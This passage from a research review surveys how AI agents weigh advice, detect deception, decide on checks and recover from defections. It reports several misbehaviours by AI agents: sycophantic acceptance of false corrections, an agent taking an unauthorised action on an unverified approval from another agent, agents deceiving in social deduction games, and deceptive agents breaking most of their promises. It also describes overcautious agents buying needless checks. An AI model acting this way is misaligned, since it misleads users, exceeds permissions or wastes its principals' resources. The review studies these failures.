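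| Peers swap roles | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both peers are wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

The model's accuracy fell only slightly when the peers swapped roles. It should have collapsed if the model had been relying on track records, so the model was mostly judging the current answers and ignoring the records. But when both peers were wrong and the model saw only their answers, it was right just 5.4% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a copy trained to work alone.

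The training probably encouraged this conformity. One of the two peers was always right, so the model could earn its reward by choosing between their answers without checking whether both were wrong. The result is stronger evidence of a problem with this kind of training than of a general tendency in language models to conform.

Zhou and colleagues' solution, Epistemic Context Learning, has two stages. In the first, the model receives only the peers' past answers and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. In the second, it receives the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the past answers. During training, the model is rewarded separately for naming the most reliable peer and for answering correctly.

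Separating the stages matters because a model that sees everything at once can use the current answers to guess which peer is reliable. When Zhou and colleagues added the reward for naming the reliable peer without separating the stages, accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 73.0% to 62.2%.

In a harder test, one of four peers was always right and the other three argued persuasively for wrong answers. With the two stages and no extra training, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on 40 difficult science questions rose from 90% to 100%. On a broader set of questions, a trained model with four billion parameters reached 90%, compared with 81% for a model about eight times its size that did not use track records. The benefit was smaller and less consistent when the other peers were weak models trying to answer correctly. In that setting, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the science questions fell from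 92.5% to 85%.

The record lists the peers' past answers but does not mark which were right, so the agent has to work that out. This is a serious limitation when the questions are too hard for the agent. On the broader set of questions, the models identified the most reliable peer at least 82% of the time. On the difficult science questions, the two smallest models did so only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

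Relying on records also leaves agents open to a peer that builds a good record and then exploits it, as in reputation systems. When the trusted peer gave a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the science questions fell from 97.5% to 35%, although it scored 90% alone. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell less, from 85% to 75%.

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the danger of misleading advice by having the agent answer the question alone first, then consider that answer alongside its peers' answers. When all four peers were wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 35% to 55%, still far below what it would have scored by ignoring them.

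### Accepting corrections and resisting manipulation

An agent that never changes its mind will resist every lie, but it will also reject honest corrections. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured how often models accept false corrections and reject true ones. They found questions that a model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then disagreed with each answer, pushing towards a wrong answer if the model was right and the right answer if it was wrong. The user only insisted, repeated the claim, mentioned expertise or cited a textbook, without giving reasons.

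Let H be the share of cases in which the agent gives way to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, turns these into two measures:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity measures how much more readily the agent gives way to users who are right than to users who are wrong. Bias is negative if the agent gives way readily to everyone and positive if it rarely gives way.

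Suppose one agent gives way to 84% of users who are right and 50% of users who are wrong, while another gives way to 50% and 16%, respectively. Both agents have a sensitivity of 1, so they are equally good at telling a correction from a manipulation. The second is less willing to give way, with a bias of 0.5 instead of −0.5, and it rejects half of all valid corrections. It would still seem much safer to an evaluator who counts only how often each agent gives way to wrong users.

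Basta and colleagues tested seven models in about 23,000 conversations:

| Model | Gave way to users who were wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3, in three sizes | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | Too close to the limit to estimate |

The ranges cover different kinds of pressure. Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way than plain disagreement did, and made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. This happened even though the wrong users cited invented textbooks and the right users cited real ones, so a model that knew the literature could have used the citation as a clue. Stronger wording made little difference, and the two GPT-6 models gave way less often as it became more forceful.

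Sensitivity here compares a model's answers to questions it knows with its answers to questions it gets wrong, and the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The figures also cover only questions on which the model's answer was stable. An agent that was already unsure might be easier to sway in either direction.

Basta and colleagues also tested instructing models to recheck an answer when a user insisted or claimed expertise, and to change it only if the recheck or a specific argument supported the change. When users claimed expertise, the instruction reduced the rate at which Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced Llama's acceptance of valid corrections from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers less often but became no better at distinguishing valid corrections from wrong ones. Sensitivity improved only for Llama, and part of that gain may come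 from moving its scores away from the limit of the scale, since it had previously agreed with nearly everyone.

Agents that abandon correct answers do not necessarily take forbidden actions. In a second study, the same models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, which had earlier abandoned almost every answer, never broke this rule in their 960 conversations without valid verification. All five still carried out at least 98% of verified requests.

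The rule was probably easier to follow because the agent had nothing to weigh once the system message showed that verification had failed. A user's claim to be an expert, by contrast, does not settle a question of law. Basta and colleagues tested only one kind of request, so agents might do worse under a rule that leaves more to their judgement.

The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those 58 involved a claim of authority. Robinson and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident during an OpenAI security evaluation. In that incident, an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised but took it after another agent posted an approval, which the first agent did not verify.

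### Deception games

Social deduction games test whether agents can detect liars without being told anyone's motives. A few players secretly work against the rest, who discuss their suspicions and vote to remove someone. In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) ran ten such games with each of three models. Each game had three traitors and seven loyal players, all using the same model.

With GPT-4o, 93% of traitors survived to the end and only 10% of loyal players' votes were for traitors. Random voting would have done better, since three of the eight other players were traitors at the first vote. With DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, 33% of traitors survived and a little over half of loyal players' votes were for traitors. Curvo suggests that models may learn to deceive faster than they learn to detect deception. But GPT-4o played both sides, so it is unclear from these games whether its traitors were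 unusually convincing or its loyal players unusually gullible. Ten games with models from 2024 are also little evidence about current models.

Deception may be hard to recognise. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us* with agents based on Llama 3.2. Another language model classified the dialogue and labelled 91.2% of deceptive statements as equivocation, such as an agent saying it was near a room but did not really see what happened. It labelled only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. A detector that compares statements with known facts would therefore miss most of the deception. Deceptive statements were more common in games with more ejections, but were not reliably linked to winning.

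Training could improve detection. *AVCORP* (2026), a collection of examples from games for training detectors, pairs labels for deceptive tactics with reasoning about what each speaker believes and wants others to believe. Earlier collections from such games offered labels or reasoning but did not pair them this way. A detector trained on games would still need testing on ordinary business messages, where most senders are honest.

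### Why agents follow bad advice

Robinson and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness is partly to blame. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their responses, and people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. This can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and this tendency might extend to advice from other agents. The explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A good test would compare one model before and after such training.

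Helpfulness training also cannot be the whole explanation. Developers train nearly all such models to be helpful, yet the models in Wu and colleagues' study discounted biased speakers in simple scenarios, and the GPT-6 models usually kept their correct answers. Llama constantly gave up its answers but followed the verification rule perfectly, which is also hard to attribute to a general eagerness to please.

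Missing context explains part of the problem. Robinson and colleagues' agents had no particular reason to suspect their adviser, and many real advisers are honest. The warning gave them one and recovered 18.1 of the 40.6 lost points, though it recovered less than one point in the coding tasks. Wu and colleagues' reminder about incentives also helped, but did not bring the models close to the rational listener.

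Context can make agents more or less trusting, but does not always improve their judgement. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, telling agents to trust their partners made them reveal more than they should. In Berdoz and colleagues' consensus games, a warning about malicious agents made honest groups less likely to agree. The warning in Robinson and colleagues' study likewise made agents lose much of the benefit of good advice.

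Robinson and colleagues favour the third explanation, that models fail to use judgements they are able to make. The success of the standard harness supports this only weakly, because an agent that never read the advice would have resisted malicious advisers just as well. The ratings and the harness with τ = 0.5 are better evidence. In the shopping and coding tasks, that version of the harness followed advice only when the model's own rating was positive, which was enough to avoid most of the bad advice while keeping the good.

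This explanation applies only when the model can judge the advice. In Basta and colleagues' study, the users who were right were correcting answers that the model consistently got wrong, so asking it to rely on its own judgement would have preserved its errors. In Zhou and colleagues' study, smaller models could not reliably tell which peer had been right about difficult science. In such cases, an agent needs outside evidence.

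The purchasing agent can compare a suspiciously cheap offer with the usual price of toner, and it should do so before it reads an adviser's argument for buying. But it cannot tell from any message whether the seller has toner in stock, however carefully it rates the offer.

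## Deciding when to check another agent's work

If a purchasing agent cannot tell from a seller's messages whether the toner exists, it can pay to find out, for example by hiring an inspector to visit the warehouse or buying the seller's delivery records from a courier. Checks cost money and take time, so the agent has to decide which ones are worth buying.

### The value of a check

The value of a check is the fall in expected loss from being able to act on its result, minus the fee. Suppose again that relying on a seller gains G = $100 if it delivers and loses L = $900 if it does not, and that it delivers with probability p. Relying on the seller has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Refusing has an expected loss of pG, because the agent may miss a bargain. Without a check, the agent picks the smaller of the two. A check that is never wrong reduces the loss to zero, so its value is

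min(pG, (1 − p)L) − fee

Before the fee, this is highest at the reliance threshold, here 0.9, where the two losses are equal at $90.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose an inspector approves 90% of the sellers that would deliver and 20% of those that would not. If p is 0.8, an approval raises it to 0.95, high enough for the agent to pay in advance. With the inspection, the agent expects to lose $36 to bad sellers that pass and $8 by refusing good ones that fail, or $44 in total. Without it, the expected loss is $80, so the inspection is worth $36 before the fee.

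If p is 0.5, an approval raises it only to 0.82. The agent would refuse either way, so the inspection is worth nothing, even though the agent is about as uncertain about the seller as it can be. If p is 0.99, a failed inspection lowers it only to 0.93, and the agent would still pay, so the inspection is worth nothing here too.

| Probability that the seller delivers | Value of a perfect check | Value of the inspection |
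|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | $0 |
| 0.7 | $70 | $9 |
| 0.8 | $80 | $36 |
| 0.9 | $90 | $63 |
| 0.95 | $45 | $26.50 |
| 0.99 | $9 | $0 |

Two checks can be worth buying together even when neither has any value alone. At p = 0.5, approvals from two independent inspectors raise the probability to 0.95, and the pair is worth $22.50 before fees. The agent can skip the second inspection if the seller fails the first.

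Whether an agent should check information depends as much on the stakes as on how doubtful the information is. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has stored a customer's address for 60 days. The agent can reasonably send routine documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. Suppose the address has a 5% chance of being out of date, not shipping costs $20, and a $1 query gives the right answer 95% of the time. The agent should then ship anything worth up to about $61 without asking, and send the query first for parcels worth between $61 and $6,840. Above $6,840, it should decline to ship and skip the query, because even a confirmed address would be wrong about 0.3% of the time.

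Wang and colleagues' program scores a check by whether it could change the decision, and looks two checks ahead if no single check is worthwhile. They warn against scoring a check by how much it should reduce the risk of one fixed action. Good results lower the estimated risk and bad results raise it, and these changes cancel out on average, so a program using this score would never check anything. In a simulated environment, their program spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. In a second environment, a simpler version spent 21.3% less but completed slightly fewer tasks.

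### Which checks language models buy

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven language models on 324 scenarios. In each scenario, the model made three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or use a substitute. The instructions stated all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

In one scenario, a partner does three jobs, and the first and last need the same skill. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at that skill. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good rises to 87.5%, but a software change then lowers it to 72.5%. Giving the partner the last job then has an expected loss of 3.18, slightly less than the 3.5 charged for a guaranteed backup. If the first job fails, the expected loss is 5.88,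 so the backup is better.

In 74 of the scenarios, the model could begin by testing one of two partners, one of which might later be replaced. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of these scenarios and not in the other 32:

| Model | All three decisions right (324 scenarios) | Unnecessary tests (32 scenarios) | Useful tests skipped (42 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
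| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Overall, the models bought an unnecessary test 48% of the time and skipped a useful one 7% of the time. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have had no benefit even without the fee, because no result could have improved a later decision. In all but one of the 108, the models tested the partner that was not going to be replaced. Information about that partner would stay relevant, but it was not worth the fee.

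Other tests had some value but cost more than they saved. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source, which would reduce its later expected losses by 0.046. Of the seven models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol bought the test, raising the total expected cost from 10.009 to 10.262.

That mistake raised the cost by only 2.5%, and most of the others also raised it fairly little. The models' excess cost, averaged over all their decisions, was between 0.2% and 8% of the gap between the best and worst options. DeepSeek and Qwen also lost some scenarios because the scoring program could not parse their replies. Each model attempted each scenario only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

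The models usually changed their behaviour when the evidence about a partner changed, but some bought too much protection. In one pair of cases, the best choice was to keep the partner's ordinary contract after good work and switch to a more expensive contract that rewarded performance after bad work. Gemini and Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after good work and an even more expensive guarantee after bad work. An evaluator who checked only whether they became more careful after bad work would have missed this overspending.

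Chu and Huang also tried giving models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, updated after every result. In 24 scenarios, they compared each model's decisions with and without the probabilities, counting only cases where the history was the same and both answers were valid. Of 396 such decisions, 18 changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six mistakes and made five new ones. Qwen got every step right in 20 scenarios instead of 12, but only two of its valid decisions improved, so most of its gain came from giving valid answers more often.

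The exact probabilities may have helped so little because most of these decisions were already right. None of the 24 scenarios was among the 74 with the unnecessary tests, so it is unknown whether exact probabilities would have prevented those tests. A model that knows the probabilities still has to work out what it would do after each result.

### Random audits

Checking every job is unnecessary if the partner responds to incentives and can be punished. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a sourcing agent to collect three quotes per order, and the sourcing agent can save $1 of work by inventing one. If an audit catches it, it loses a $9 deposit and does not keep the $1. Let g be the gain from cheating when there is no audit, f the loss when an audit catches it, and q the probability of an audit. The expected gain from cheating is

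(1 − q)g − qf

An agent's expected profit from cheating is zero when q, the share of jobs audited, equals g/(g + f), where g is its gain if it isn't caught and f is its loss if it is. With g = 1 and f = 9, q is 10%, so auditing slightly more than one job in ten makes cheating unprofitable. If an audit costs $2, auditing at this rate costs about 20 cents per job.

Once nobody cheats, however, audits find nothing, so an agent that valued each check separately would stop auditing, and the sourcing agent could start cheating again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the equilibrium when the inspector cannot commit to a policy. The inspector still audits 10% of jobs, but the sourcing agent cheats on a share c/(g + f) of them, where c is the cost of an audit. With $2 audits, that share is 20%. The model assumes that the inspector collects the fine when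 it catches a cheat and loses g when it misses one.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by having the principal commit to audit probabilities before anyone decides whether to cheat. The manufacturer could use ordinary software to choose jobs at random and audit them regardless of what the purchasing agent thinks. The sourcing agent must not be able to predict which jobs the software will choose, or it will cheat only on the others.

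The 10% figure also holds only if an audit always detects cheating. If an audit detects it with probability λ, the required audit rate rises to g/(λ(g + f)). With λ = 0.8 the rate is 12.5%, and if λ is below 0.1, even auditing every job is not enough. Repeated audits help against a partner that keeps cheating. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor that inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in those it inspects. The auditor's chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one year and about 69% over three.

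The penalty must also be enforceable. Without the deposit, a sourcing agent could escape the penalty by changing its name, so f would be zero and the required audit rate would be 100%. The penalty must also be large enough relative to what the agent could gain by cheating. A $9 deposit from a seller that could steal $900 would require auditing 99% of orders. Das and colleagues mention that Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the maximum fee, catching about 5% of evaders would be enough.

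Raising the penalty is cheaper than auditing more often. With a $99 deposit, the purchasing agent would need to audit only 1% of jobs. But an honest agent would lose $99 instead of $9 if an audit wrongly failed it, so it might refuse the work. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats detection and penalties as separate choices and analyses the trade-off between them when honest applicants can be falsely accused.

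Audits cannot deter honest mistakes, and an attacker who hijacks the sourcing agent does not lose the deposit. For those risks, the agent relying on the work has to decide whether a check is worth doing for the problems it might catch.

### What too much suspicion costs

Research on how people use machines has long treated excessive distrust as a problem. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting automation that could help). They reported that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger was. Message filters with too many false positives create the same problem. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, reported that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

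An agent that wrongly distrusts a partner may also never discover the mistake. Suppose a seller delivers 95% of its orders but fails on the first. The beta formula gives it a score of 1/3. If the purchasing agent never orders from it again, the score stays at 1/3, and the agent never learns that the seller is reliable. An agent that wrongly trusts a bad seller keeps ordering, so it gets evidence of its mistake the next time a delivery fails.

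Using a backup can hide the same information. In another of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser alone. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 compared with 1.860), but the agent would then learn only whether at least one route had worked, not whose advice was good. Over all three steps, reserving both had the higher cost, at 9.282 compared with 8.681. In 15 scenarios where learning outweighed an immediate saving, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the saving every time, Claude Sonnet 5 took it 14 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol never took it.

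Suspicion can lose good contributions even when it avoids bad ones. The vigilance harness, for example, lost most of the benefit of helpful advice. Suspicion can also delay a decision so long that the delay becomes the main danger. Chen (2026) studied this in *Trust Between AI Agents*, using a game where four agents must escape from a room. Each agent solves one part of a password and can spend a coin to check another agent's part. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, but if nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random. Three of the agents ran the same language model, and a script controlled the fourth, which sometimes gave wrong answers.

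Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game, and 44% of its agents survived. GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks per game, and 84% of its agents survived. Most deaths happened because nobody volunteered (99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% for GPT-5.1). The game was designed to punish waiting, so these results provide little evidence about how much to check when delay is harmless.

After the scripted agent made an error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at that agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept checking the whole team, including partners that had done nothing wrong. The timing of errors also mattered. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% at one that had failed in games 1 and 5. Two failures in a row may indicate a lasting fault, but the second partner had failed more recently. Chen ran only ten series of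 games for each model and pattern of errors, so these comparisons are rough.

Suspicion can make both buyers and sellers less willing to deal. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) models principals that give their own agents rigid rules when they cannot see how the other side's agent works. The sellers' agents release less information, and the buyers' agents demand better terms.

### Retaliation and forgiveness

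Suspicion can also turn one accident into a lasting conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other 3. Each player gains 2 points per round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If they play repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

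Tit-for-tat works badly when moves sometimes go wrong. If A defects by accident, B defects in the next round, then A retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting. A second accident can end the cycle or leave both defecting. As *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes, two such players do no better in the long run than two that choose at random. Here each would earn an average of 1 per round instead of 2, even if accidents were rare.

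Generous tit-for-tat reduces the damage by forgiving some defections. If each player forgives a third of them and 5% of moves go wrong, the players cooperate 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% under ordinary tit-for-tat. Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. Let b be the benefit a player receives when the other cooperates, c the cost of cooperating, and s the share of defections that a player forgives. One defection saves the defector c now and costs it an expected (1 − s)b in the next round, so defecting is unprofitable only if

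s < 1 − c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can forgive up to two-thirds of defections.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. A "contrite" version of tit-for-tat, which does not retaliate when punished for its own mistakes, restored cooperation even faster against players that had adapted. But contrition requires a player to know that the mistake was its own.

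People seem to make similar allowances. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers play the game for money. In most sessions, each move had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. Where cooperation could be sustained, players cooperated 63% to 77% of the time immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. Successful strategies ignored the first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing a later one. When the benefit of cooperating was only 1.5 times the cost, always defecting earned the most. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) also concludes that forgiveness fails if cooperation is worth too little or exploiters dominate the population.

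Agents can also use messages to recover from an accident. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, play 30 rounds with 10% of moves reversed. Agents told only to maximise their own payoff returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them. One agent, for example, announced a defection but said it hoped both would cooperate afterwards, and two rounds later they did.

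Agents told to deceive used the same messages as cover, breaking 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the two-player game, their partners could respond by defecting. Retaliating was harder in a four-player game with a shared resource that some players had to maintain, because the others could not punish a deceiver without also letting the resource deteriorate for themselves. In that game, allowing messages raised a single deceiver's earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered those of each of the three benevolent agents from 2.14 to 1.38.
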